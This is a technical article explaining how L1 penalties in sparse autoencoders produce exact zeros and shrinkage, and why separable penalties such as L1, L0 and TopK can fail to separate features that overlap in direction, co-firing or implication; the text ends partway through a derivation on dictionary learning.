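# L1 sparsity penalties on learned features, and why they can fail to separate features that overlap

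## Features, sparse codes and three kinds of overlap

An L1 penalty is a term in a training objective that grows with the sum of the absolute values of a set of numbers. In interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network's internal numbers represent, the penalty usually applies to a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a list of features. The penalty keeps this list short. The penalty for using two features together is the sum of their separate penalties, however the features are related. Two features can overlap in three ways: they may resemble each other, they may nearly always occur together, or one may never occur without the other. Whether training gives each feature its own entry in the list depends on which kind of overlap they have.

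### Features as directions

For every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, each layer of a language model produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This list is the activation vector x, a point in a space of m dimensions. Single coordinates of x seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers look at directions instead. For example, the property "this text is French" might correspond to a shift of x along one fixed direction that involves many coordinates.

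Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out this picture in a study of very small networks. A feature is, loosely, an interpretable property of the input; they offered three working definitions and committed firmly to none. In a linear representation each feature i has a direction wᵢ, and the activation vector is a weighted sum

x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where fᵢ says how strongly feature i is present. The property itself may depend on the text in a complicated way. Only the step from feature values to x is linear. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that the activations of real networks have roughly this form. Word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word, supplied a familiar piece of evidence: the vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" lands near the vector for "queen".

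Some properties may need more than one direction to represent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes experiments that found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles, each in a two-dimensional plane. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) accordingly lets each feature occupy a small subspace. But a circle does not prove that a feature needs more than one direction. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) obtained a circle of months from a network whose inputs held every month as a separate yes-or-no feature. Giving each feature one direction is therefore an assumption, and it is the most favourable one for the methods discussed here.

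A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more than m features must therefore use some directions that are not perpendicular to each other, which is called superposition. The Welch bound, published in 1974, limits how small the overlap can be. Among n directions in m dimensions, with n greater than m, at least one pair has a cosine whose absolute value is no smaller than √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). For three directions in a plane the bound is 0.5, and three arrows at 120° to one another attain it. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions it is only about 0.035, which is why Elhage and colleagues could describe directions as almost orthogonal. Even a small overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading taken along one direction includes a little of every active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

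Overlap in this sense is a relation between directions, and the responses of single neurons are a poor guide to it. Suppose two features lie along the axes of two neurons. Rotating both directions by 45° in the plane they span makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular.

Superposition is useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in a single dimension. One points along +1 and the other along −1, so x = f₁ − f₂. Each feature independently takes the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A decoder that assigns positive x to the first feature and negative x to the second is wrong only when both are present, which has probability p². At p = 0.05 this decoder recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear decoder recovers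 50% at any p. But x is 0 both when the two features are present and when neither is, so no decoder can distinguish these cases. How well the features can be recovered therefore depends on how often they occur together as well as on their directions.

### Dictionaries and codes

An interpretability researcher sees many activation vectors but doesn't know the directions or the feature values. The vocabulary for this problem comes from dictionary learning, an older branch of signal processing. A dictionary D is a matrix whose columns, called atoms, are candidate directions. A code z is a list of activations for a given input, one per atom. The reconstruction Dz is the sum of the atoms, each multiplied by its activation.

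Take a plane and three atoms of length 1: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The vector x = (3, 4) has more than one exact code:

- z = (3, 4, 0), that is, 3d₁ + 4d₂;
- z = (0, 0, 5), that is, 5d₃.

L0 is the number of nonzero entries in the code, which is 2 for the first code and 1 for the second. L1 is the sum of the entries' absolute values, which is 7 for the first and 5 for the second. As t goes from 0 to 5, the code (3 − 0.6t, 4 − 0.8t, t) changes continuously from the first to the second, and its L1 falls steadily as 7 − 0.4t. Among these exact codes, the second has the smallest L1, and it uses only d₃.

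The code with the lower L1 penalty is correct if the network has one feature along d₃. If the network instead has two features, along d₁ and d₂, that happened to take the values 3 and 4 on this input, the code has merged them. We cannot tell which is the case from a single input, but we sometimes can from many inputs, for example if d₁ and d₂ also appear without each other.

When the dictionary itself has to come from the data, training looks for atoms and codes that make the following loss small on average over the inputs:

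loss = ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, weighted by a positive number λ. Activations are non-negative, so their L1 norm is their sum. Atoms are fixed at length 1; otherwise, training could double every atom and halve every activation, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. With λ = 0.1, the two exact codes in the example have losses of 0.7 and 0.5. The penalty is separable, meaning it is a sum of terms that each depend on only one activation.

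Many papers omit the factor ½, including *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark that tests sparse autoencoders on artificial data. Without this factor, a given λ has the effect of λ/2 in the form above.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes its code in a single pass. Its encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then multiplies this code by D and adds another bias vector to give the reconstruction. Each hidden unit is called a latent, and its column of D is the atom it contributes when active. Shi and colleagues distinguish "latent" from "feature" because the method is supposed to establish that the two match. The researcher chooses the number of latents, but nobody knows how many features a trained language model has.

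### Overlap in direction, in firing and by implication

Two features overlap in direction when their vectors are not perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between the vectors measures this overlap, and for vectors of length 1 it equals the dot product w₁·w₂. It is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones and −1 for opposite ones, like the two features that shared one dimension above. The coherence of a dictionary describes how large these cosines get between different atoms. For their artificial features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a less strict measure. They take each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature, then average these values over all features. Their standard data set, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, has an average of about 0.15.

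Overlap in firing depends on which inputs the two features fire on, not on their geometry. A feature fires on an input when its value there is above zero. Let p₁₁ be the probability that both features fire, p₁₀ that only the first does, and p₀₁ that only the second does. The first fires with probability p₁ = p₁₁ + p₁₀, and the second with probability p₂ = p₁₁ + p₀₁. If the two are independent, p₁₁ = p₁p₂. A larger p₁₁ means that they fire together more often than they would by chance, and a smaller one means less often.

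In implication, the second feature never fires without the first, so p₀₁ = 0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of "golden retriever", "dog" and "animal", in which each term implies the next. The second feature is the more specific of the pair, and it cannot fire more often than the first.

This table uses invented probabilities to show how little you can infer about one kind of overlap from another. The last column is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two firing patterns.

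| Pair | Cosine | p₁₁ | p₁₀ | p₀₁ | p₁p₂ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular, almost always together | 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Nearly parallel, never together | 0.96 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Perpendicular, second implies first | 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.29 |

In the top row, the directions could be (1, 0) and (0, 1). They are perpendicular, but both features fire on about four in five of the inputs where either one does. In the middle row, the directions could be (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28). No input contains both features, but when each has strength 1, their activation vectors are only 0.28 apart, compared with 1.41 for a perpendicular pair. The days of the week are a plausible real example of the middle row. A network might store them in a shared subspace, as *Spectral Superposition* (2026) suggests, because it needs to represent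 their cyclic order, but a single token rarely names two days.

Implication needs its own definition because a search for strongly correlated pairs could easily miss it, even though it always makes p₁₁ larger than p₁p₂ (unless the general feature fires on every input). In the bottom row, the second feature fires only when the first does, but their correlation is a modest 0.29 because the first, general feature mostly fires alone.

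Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build their artificial data so that an experimenter can set each kind of overlap separately. They draw the feature directions at random and can then push them apart. To decide which features fire, they draw correlated random numbers, one per feature, and compare each with a threshold that gives the feature its intended frequency. Finally, they set every specific feature to zero wherever its general feature does not fire. They can also make sibling features mutually exclusive, so that "dog" and "bird" both imply "animal" but never fire together.

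In a trained network the kinds of overlap may well be linked, and features that often fire together can end up with directions that overlap either less or more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual argument that rare features can share a neighbourhood of directions because they seldom fire at once and so seldom interfere. Prieto and colleagues found the reverse. They trained an autoencoder to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia text, and words that occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", received directions that point partly the same way. The interference then helps, because it adds to the reading for a word that is probably present anyway. Related words formed clear clusters when the network had 200 dimensions and weaker ones at 800, and the clusters returned when training also penalised large weights. These are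 small networks with a known list of features, so the results show that co-firing can produce overlap in direction, but not how often this happens in language models.

### What it means to separate two features

An SAE separates two features when each has its own latent, that latent is active on exactly the inputs where its feature fires, and its atom points in the feature's direction. An L1 penalty makes the activations of active latents too small, an effect called shrinkage, but two features can be perfectly separated despite it.

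Real dictionaries meet these conditions only approximately, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score direction and firing separately. For direction, they pair latents with features one to one to maximize the total absolute cosine similarity, then report the average cosine similarity of the pairs. For firing, they treat each latent as a detector of the feature it most resembles. Precision is the share of the latent's activations where the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent activates.

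A good score on one of these does not guarantee a good score on the other. Suppose that, for the implication pair in the table, a latent is active exactly when both features fire, and its atom lies halfway between their directions. Since the specific feature never fires alone, the latent detects it with perfect precision and recall, but the atom has a cosine of only 0.71 with that feature's direction. The opposite failure occurred in a toy experiment recounted by Shi and colleagues, in which each of 22 features had a matching atom with a cosine above 0.90. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of the 22 features had a latent that never activated when the feature was present, compared with as many as 17 in a degraded dictionary.

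All of this assumes a list of true features to compare with, which exists for artificial data but not for a language model. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may itself merge correlated properties, as in the experiments of Prieto and colleagues, and a latent that merges them too could then describe the network accurately. No training objective can separate two features that always fire together and in the same proportion. Every activation they produce lies along the single direction of their weighted sum, so the activations hold no information about how to split that direction into the two features.

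## How an L1 penalty switches activations off, and what it assumes

An SAE can separate two features only if each latent is zero on the inputs where its feature is absent. The calculation for one latent shows how an L1 penalty produces exact zeros and why it also makes the remaining activations too small. Several newer methods correct this shrinkage, but their penalty for using two latents together, like L1's, does not depend on how often the two fire together. For features that overlap, this matters more than the shrinkage.

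### One latent at a time

Suppose the dictionary has a single atom d of length 1, and call a = d·x the reading of the input along that atom. The part of x perpendicular to d adds a fixed amount to the reconstruction error, whatever the activation z is. The best activation is therefore the non-negative z that minimises

½(a − z)² + λz

For positive z, the slope of this expression is z − a + λ. If a is larger than λ, the slope is zero at z = a − λ, and this is the minimum. If a is λ or less, the slope is positive at every positive z, so switching the latent on by any amount raises the loss, and the minimum is at z = 0. One formula covers both cases:

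z = max(a − λ, 0)

This rule is called soft thresholding. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) derives the version for codes with negative entries. The derivation relies on the corner of |z| at zero, where the slope of the penalty jumps from −λ to λ, so zero remains the minimum for every reading between −λ and λ.

A penalty on the square of the activation, ½λz², has no such corner. Its slope is λz, and the best activation is a/(1 + λ). The table compares the two penalties for a strong and a weak reading, with λ = 0.2.

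| Penalty | Best activation | a = 1 | a = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λz | max(a − λ, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Squared, ½λz² | a/(1 + λ) | 0.83 | 0.125 |

The L1 penalty subtracts 0.2 from each reading, stopping at zero, so any reading of 0.2 or less becomes zero. The squared penalty divides each reading by 1.2, which shrinks positive readings but never makes them zero.

The 2014 monograph *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* compares L1 and squared penalties to forces. An L1 penalty pulls the activation towards zero with constant strength λ, however small the activation is. A squared penalty's pull is proportional to the activation, so it fades as the activation approaches zero. The monograph illustrates this with an object hanging from a spring above the ground. Gravity pulls with constant force, so a heavy enough object comes to rest on the ground, at a height of exactly zero.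 If a second spring replaces gravity, its pull weakens as the object descends, and the object does not reach the ground.

When all the atoms are perpendicular, the formula applies to each latent separately. When atoms overlap, the reconstruction error makes the best value of one latent depend on the others. Raising λ then usually leaves fewer latents active, but *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* gives an example in which more latents become active. Once λ is as large as the largest reading, every latent is zero.

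With a single latent, an SAE can compute the soft-thresholding formula without solving a minimisation problem for each input, because an encoder with weights d and bias −λ outputs ReLU(d·x − λ). In *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*, Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) studied how training could arrive at such a bias. They assumed centred, uncorrelated inputs and Gaussian reconstruction errors. Under these assumptions, a strong enough penalty on a latent's average activation makes gradient descent lower its average pre-activation (the encoder's output before the ReLU), so more of its activations are exactly zero. This requires a bias, because without one the average pre-activation on centred data is always zero, which limits how rarely a latent can fire. The ReLU matters too, because a smooth alternative such as softplus gives small activations instead of zeros.

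### The corners of the L1 ball

The zeros also have a geometric explanation. Instead of adding a penalty to the loss, we can limit the sum of the activations to a fixed budget, here 1, and look for the code with the smallest error within it. The two problems are essentially equivalent, since every budget corresponds to some λ. With two latents, the non-negative codes within the budget fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). This triangle is a quarter of the L1 ball, the diamond with four corners on the axes that the codes would fill if activations could be negative and we summed their absolute values.

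If the two atoms are perpendicular, the best code is the point in the triangle of allowed codes nearest to the pair of readings. For readings of 2 and 0.7, that point is the corner (1, 0), where the second latent is off. If the budget limited the sum of squares instead, the allowed codes would fill a quarter of a disc, and the nearest point would be about (0.94, 0.33), with both latents on.

The example is typical because a corner is the nearest point for a whole region of readings. Any pair of positive readings in which the first exceeds the second by 1 or more leads to (1, 0), while only readings along a single line lead to (0.5, 0.5), the middle of the sloping edge. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* proves that, in general, the more zeros a code has, the higher the dimension of the set of readings that lead to it. This is why the L1 norm is commonly called sparsity-inducing,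 a description that *Geometry of Sparsity-Inducing Norms* (2025) traces to the picture in Tibshirani's 1996 paper on regression with an L1 penalty, now known as the lasso.

### Why not penalise the count itself?

A short list of features has a low L0, but L1 penalises the sum of the activations instead because L0 is hard to minimise. Minimising L0 means choosing among sets of latents, and an SAE with 16,384 latents has about 10¹⁴⁶ different sets of 50. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the number of latents grows. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* suggests that exact solutions are practical only up to about 30 variables.

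The difficulty comes from overlap between atoms. If the atoms are all perpendicular, each latent can be decided separately. Leaving off a latent with reading a adds ½a² to the error, and switching it on adds λ to the penalty. The best code therefore keeps every reading above √(2λ) at its full value and sets the rest to zero, which is called hard thresholding. With λ = 0.02 the threshold is 0.2, the same as for the L1 penalty in the table, but a reading of 1 stays at 1 instead of falling to 0.8.

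The count has a second drawback for training by gradient descent. It stays the same when an activation changes slightly, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The L1 penalty has a useful gradient, and for a fixed dictionary it makes the loss convex in the code, so that any local minimum is also a global one. (The loss is not convex in the dictionary and the code together.)

*Low Complexity Regularization of Linear Inverse Problems* (2014) describes a sense in which L1 is the natural convex substitute for L0. The codes of length at most 1 with no more than one active latent form segments along the axes, and the smallest convex shape containing these segments is the L1 ball.

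The L1 penalty is a convenient substitute for counting active units, but it can be inaccurate. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) compared soft thresholding, which results from the L1 penalty, with penalties closer to the count in a model of how the visual cortex encodes images. All the methods produced units tuned to edges of particular orientations. When the codes were sparse enough, the units also developed the more varied response patterns found in the cortex, but soft thresholding reconstructed the images much less accurately at this level of sparsity.

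### Shrinkage

Soft thresholding subtracts λ from strong readings as well as weak ones. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the consequence with one latent whose true value is 1. The paper's loss omits the factor ½, so with a coefficient of 1 it is (1 − z)² + z. This loss is 1 at the correct activation, z = 1, and falls to its minimum of 0.75 at z = 1/2. The latent is active in both cases, so the lower loss comes with no gain in sparsity. In the form used here, the same case has λ = 0.5, and soft thresholding gives the same halved activation, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

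The L1 penalty shrinks every active latent by the same amount, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength. At λ = 0.2, a reading of 10 loses 2% and a reading of 0.25 loses 80%.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage in a trained SAE by finding the number γ such that dividing all reconstructions by γ gives the smallest error. γ is 1 when there is no systematic bias and 0.5 in the one-latent example. On the neurons of a one-layer language model, SAEs with an L1 penalty had γ below 1, and γ fell further as the penalty's coefficient increased.

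Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a different test. They ran a trained SAE, recorded which latents were active on each input, then recalculated only those latents' activations to minimise the error. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, the recalculated activations were larger on average. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated this test on the toy network with 22 features mentioned earlier. The L1 SAE's activations rose by 22.5%, which recovered 91.2% of its reconstruction gap. The activations of an SAE without an L1 penalty changed by −0.05%.

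In language models, an L1 penalty apparently does more harm than shrinking the activations, so multiplying them by a suitable number doesn't fully repair the damage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took an SAE trained with an L1 penalty, froze the directions in its encoder and decoder, and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the performance gap with their own method remained. They concluded that the L1 penalty had also led to worse directions. Gao and colleagues also found that recalculating the activations closed only part of the gap between their method and SAEs with an L1 penalty. Bal's much larger figure may reflect an easier problem. In the sparsest L1 SAEs in that work, about three quarters of the features already had a closely matching atom, so the activations were the main thing left to fix.

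### Methods that reduce shrinkage

In a standard SAE, one number determines both whether a latent is on and how strongly. The gated SAE of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues uses a gate to decide whether each latent is active and a separate calculation, which shares most of its weights with the gate, to set the strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate's pre-activations, so it no longer pulls the strengths down. An on/off gate has no useful gradient, so the loss includes a second reconstruction to train it, made from the gate's pre-activations through a frozen copy of the decoder. Gated SAEs had γ close to 1, meaning their reconstructions showed little shrinkage. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, they typically needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs for a comparable reconstruction. In a blinded comparison, human raters found latents from the two about equally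 interpretable.

A JumpReLU also switches off small activations, using a threshold θ for each latent. Pre-activations above θ pass unchanged, and those below it become zero. With θ = 0.2, pre-activations of 1 and 0.15 become 1 and 0. An ordinary ReLU cannot produce this pair of outputs, because setting the 0.15 to zero requires a bias of −0.15 or lower, which also reduces the 1 to 0.85 or less.

The threshold θ makes it possible to penalize the number of active latents directly. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses the squared error plus λ times that number as its loss. A small change in θ usually affects neither term on a given input, so the ordinary gradient is zero. The average loss over many inputs does change smoothly, because some inputs have pre-activations very close to θ, and the method estimates the gradient from those inputs. On Gemma 2 9B, a language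 model from Google, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than gated SAEs at the same L0. They also had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens. Such latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the latents in an SAE with about 131,000.

Gao and colleagues remove the L1 penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero. The main loss is just the reconstruction error, so no penalty shrinks the remaining activations. The researcher sets L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. This made training easier to scale, which allowed them to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

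Reweighted L1, a method from signal processing, adjusts the strength of the L1 penalty for each coefficient. Candès, Wakin and Boyd (2007), in *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted ℓ1 Minimization*, solve a series of problems in which each coefficient's weight is calculated from the previous solution. Suppose the weight is 0.1/(z + 0.1), so that an inactive latent keeps the full penalty and a strongly active one gets a much smaller penalty. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the first solution is 0.8. The weight then falls to 0.11, so only about 0.02 is subtracted and the next solution is 0.98. A reading of 0.15 starts at zero and stays there. Repeating this procedure amounts to replacing the L1 penalty with one proportional to log(z + 0.1), which is steep near zero and nearly flat for large activations.

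*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) calls TopK the "now-standard" variant, and *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, adopts it specifically to avoid shrinkage. Jacquier and colleagues still use an L1 penalty in SAEs trained on image models, but they apply it only to the latents that TopK is about to discard, where shrinkage does no harm. With k = 32 on one image classifier, the average similarity score for a latent's top images rose from 0.346 to 0.474, with no loss in reconstruction quality. For another model, it rose only from 0.586 to 0.594.

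None of this guarantees better separation. In Bal's toy network, the number of active latents made more difference than the choice between L1 and TopK. TopK with k = 4 found a closely matching atom for every feature, while an L1 SAE with an average of 4.4 active latents found one for 77% of features. With eight or nine active latents, both methods did badly, at 27% for L1 and 23% for TopK.

### Separable penalties

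The remedies above change the price of a single latent. What matters for overlapping features is how the prices of two latents combine.

In symbols, a separable penalty P has the form

P(z) = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + φ₃(z₃) + …

The derivative ∂P/∂zⱼ is the rate at which the penalty grows as latent j becomes more active. The cross-derivative ∂²P/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ describes how that rate changes as latent i becomes more active, and in a separable penalty it is zero for every pair of different latents. Under L1, the rate is λ for any active latent, regardless of the other latents' activations. For example, raising a "golden retriever" latent from 0 to 2 adds 2λ to the penalty whether a "dog" latent, a "tax law" latent, or no other latent is already active.

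The L0 count jumps when a latent switches on, so the derivative test doesn't apply, but an equivalent test uses differences. The penalty for having two latents on, minus the penalty for each alone, plus the penalty for having neither on, should be zero. For L0, this is 2λ − λ − λ + 0 = 0. The JumpReLU loss uses this count and allows a different threshold for each latent, but no threshold depends on which other latents are active.

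Most alternatives to L1 in the older literature are separable too. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* describes penalties that apply the same concave function, such as the logarithm behind reweighted L1, to each coefficient and add the results. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review, reports that few papers on sparse autoencoders at the time used L1. Some used log(1 + z²), and others pushed each latent's average activation towards a low target such as 0.05. This last penalty averages over many inputs, but it still treats each latent separately.

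The L1 penalty is separable, but the reconstruction error connects latents whose atoms overlap, so the loss as a whole is not. The reconstruction error measures how well the atoms add up to x, and doesn't depend on whether a particular combination of features is common or rare.

### L1 as an independent prior

Probability theory gives another way to state what a separable penalty leaves out. Suppose that each activation comes from an exponential distribution with rate r, so that its density is r·e^(−rz) for z ≥ 0. Suppose also that the activations are independent. The density of the whole code is then the product of the separate densities, and for n latents its negative logarithm is

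r Σᵢ zᵢ − n log r

The first part is an L1 penalty, and the second is a constant.

To get the complete loss, suppose further that x is Dz plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each coordinate. The negative logarithm of the probability of x given z is ‖x − Dz‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Adding the two expressions and multiplying by σ² gives

½‖x − Dz‖² + σ²r Σᵢ zᵢ + constant

This is the loss from the first section, with λ = σ²r. Under these assumptions, the code with the lowest loss is the most probable code for x. If activations can be negative, the same argument works with a Laplace (two-sided exponential) distribution.

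The exponential prior assumes that features are independent and that they all have the same distribution, but an L1 penalty can work even when both assumptions are false. The prior also doesn't match real sparse features, which are absent from most inputs, because an exponential variable is never exactly zero. With σ² = 1 and λ = 0.2, the average activation under this prior is 5, and about 82% of activations are greater than 1. L1 codes still contain zeros because the prior's density is highest at zero and the method picks the most probable code.

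The exponential shape is specific to L1, but the independence assumption applies to any penalty P that is a sum over latents, because e^(−P) is then a product of separate densities, one for each latent. Changing the function φ changes the assumed distribution of each activation but leaves the activations independent. For instance, L0, the number of active latents, corresponds to latents that switch on independently with a common probability p below ½. Each active latent then adds log((1 − p)/p) to the negative log-probability.

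### What the independence assumption costs, in bits

The effect of ignoring a dependence can be measured in bits, a natural unit from coding theory. In an efficient code, an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits to record, so rarer events have longer descriptions.

In one example, the second feature fires only when the first does. The first fires on 25% of inputs (p₁ = 0.25) and the second on 5% (p₂ = 0.05), so p₁₁ = 0.05, p₁₀ = 0.20 and p₀₁ = 0. Recording that the first feature fires takes −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits, and recording that the second fires takes −log₂ 0.05 = 4.32 bits, so a code that treats them as independent uses 6.32 bits when both fire. A joint code, which assigns one description to each combination, needs only 4.32 bits, because the combination has probability 0.05. It needs no extra bits for the first feature, because the second already implies it.

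The excess of 2 bits is the pointwise mutual information of the two events:

log₂(p₁₁/(p₁p₂)) = log₂(0.05/0.0125) = 2

The table gives the comparison for every combination that occurs, including the bits needed to record that a feature is absent.

| Features firing | Probability | Independent code (bits) | Joint code (bits) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.05 | 6.32 | 4.32 | 2.00 |
| First only | 0.20 | 2.07 | 2.32 | −0.25 |
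| Neither | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

Averaged over all inputs, the independent code uses 1.10 bits and the joint code 0.99. The difference of about 0.11 bits is the mutual information between the two features. It is small because both features fire on only one input in twenty, but the independent code's extra bits are concentrated on those inputs.

Changing what the latents stand for can avoid most of this excess while keeping the independent code. Suppose one latent fires when only the first feature is present, and another, composed latent fires when both are. These fire on 20% and 5% of inputs, and never together. Coding them independently takes 1.01 bits per input on average instead of 1.10, but neither latent now matches the first feature, which is present whenever either latent fires.

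This example shows the direction of the effect, but not its size in an SAE. An L1 penalty doesn't use the frequencies p₁ and p₂. Each unit of activation adds λ to the loss whether the feature is common or rare, so the 2 bits are not a term in the loss. Under L1, the size of the incentive to merge features depends on their strengths and directions as well as how often they fire.

Assuming independence can also give a combination too short a description. Suppose two features each fire on 10% of inputs but never together, like the nearly parallel pair in the earlier table. A code that treats them as independent still assigns a 6.64-bit description to both firing. Similarly, an L1 penalty adds nothing extra for the combination when "Monday" and "Tuesday" are both active on a single token.

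### TopK and other penalties that are not separable

TopK isn't separable, because whether a latent is active depends on whether at least k others have larger pre-activations. Written as a penalty, TopK is zero when at most k latents are active and infinite otherwise. With k = 1, the penalty is zero if either of two latents is active alone but infinite if both are, so it fails the difference test.

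Yet the latents interact only by competing for the k places. Suppose a token mentions a golden retriever, and the SAE has separate latents for "golden retriever", "dog" and "animal". Activating all three uses three places, just as three unrelated latents would, even though the first implies the other two. A composed latent that covered all three would free two places for other features. Gao and colleagues regard the fixed number as a limitation because every token has to use exactly k latents, however much there is to describe. Letting the number vary between tokens would fix that problem, but "dog" and "golden retriever" would still take up as many places as "dog" and "tax law".

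The second penalty that Jacquier and colleagues tested is another example. It divides the L1 norm of the activations by their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio doesn't change when all activations double, so the penalty doesn't push their overall size down. For n equally strong latents the ratio is √n, so a second latent adds 0.41 and a fourth adds only 0.27. The amount a latent adds therefore depends on the rest of the code. But the ratio depends only on the sizes of the activations, so exchanging one active latent for another of the same strength leaves it unchanged, whichever features the two latents represent.

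A penalty can therefore be non-separable and still penalize every pair of latents equally. To penalize some pairs more than others, the loss needs a pairwise term whose value depends on which two latents are active, as in some of the penalties discussed later.

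## How sparse autoencoders relate to dictionary learning

Classical dictionary learning solves a minimisation problem for every input. Because the reconstruction error is part of that problem, each atom's coefficient depends on how much of the input the overlapping atoms reconstruct. An SAE instead computes the coefficients in a single pass through an encoder, which can only approximate this dependence. Some of an SAE's errors on overlapping features therefore come from its encoder, and changing the penalty would not remove them.

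### From images to language models

The objective comes from research on vision. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), wanted to explain why many cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular position and angle. They modelled small patches of photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns, and minimised the squared error of this sum plus a sparseness penalty on each pattern's weight. They tried three penalties, including the absolute value (an L1 penalty), and all three gave similar results. After training on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, most of the 192 patterns were localised and oriented, much like the cells' preferred stimuli.

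Olshausen and Field pursued sparseness as a way to make the weights as statistically independent as possible. They also noted that their cost function can be read as a prior under which the weights are independent, so the method has assumed independence from the start. In tests on artificial images, the method recovered the patterns used to make the images, even when those patterns were not perpendicular.

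Researchers in statistics and signal processing arrived at the same objective for a dictionary known in advance. In Tibshirani's lasso, the columns of D are measured variables and the code is a list of regression coefficients. Basis pursuit, which Chen, Donoho and Saunders developed in the 1990s, picks the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that reproduce x exactly. This rule chose (0, 0, 5) over (3, 4, 0) in the first section. A version for noisy data allows some error and minimises ½‖x − Dz‖² plus an L1 penalty.

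In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues applied SAEs with this objective to language models, as did Bricken, Templeton and colleagues in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The second group, at Anthropic, trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They had already tried several classical methods. They chose the SAE, which they called a "weak dictionary learning algorithm", partly because it could handle so much data. They also worried that a stronger method might find features that the model itself could not extract from its activations.

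Bricken and colleagues averaged the squared error over the 512 coordinates but summed the activations in the penalty, so we need to convert their coefficients before comparing them with the λ used here. Multiplying their loss by 256 gives ½‖x − Dz‖² for the first term, so a coefficient of c in their loss corresponds to λ = 256c in ours.

L1 is no longer the usual choice for new SAEs. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK as the state of the art in efficiency. BatchTopK applies the TopK rule to a whole batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can differ between inputs. All three keep the single-pass encoder and its limits.

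### Learning codes and atoms in turn

Classical dictionary learning starts from some initial dictionary, often a random one, and repeats three steps:

1. With D fixed, find the code z for each input that minimises ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.
2. With the codes fixed, change D to reduce the total squared error. The penalty doesn't contain D, so it plays no part in this step.
3. Rescale every atom to length 1.

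Because the combined problem is not convex, the result can depend on the initial dictionary.

For a dictionary with a single atom, step 2 has a simple solution. The new atom is Σ zx / Σ z², where the sums run over the inputs, so inputs with strong activations count most. For several atoms, the best dictionary satisfies

D (Σ zzᵀ) = Σ xzᵀ

The entry of Σ zzᵀ for latents i and j is the sum of zᵢzⱼ over all inputs. It is large when the two latents are often strongly active together, so co-firing affects the atoms through this entry.

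An SAE updates its encoder and decoder together at each training step instead of alternating in this way. The decoder's update uses whatever codes the encoder currently produces.

Step 3 is there because of the penalty. Suppose an atom has length c, and let r be the reading of the input along its direction. The latent adds y = cz to the reconstruction along that direction, and in terms of y the loss is

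½(r − y)² + (λ/c)y

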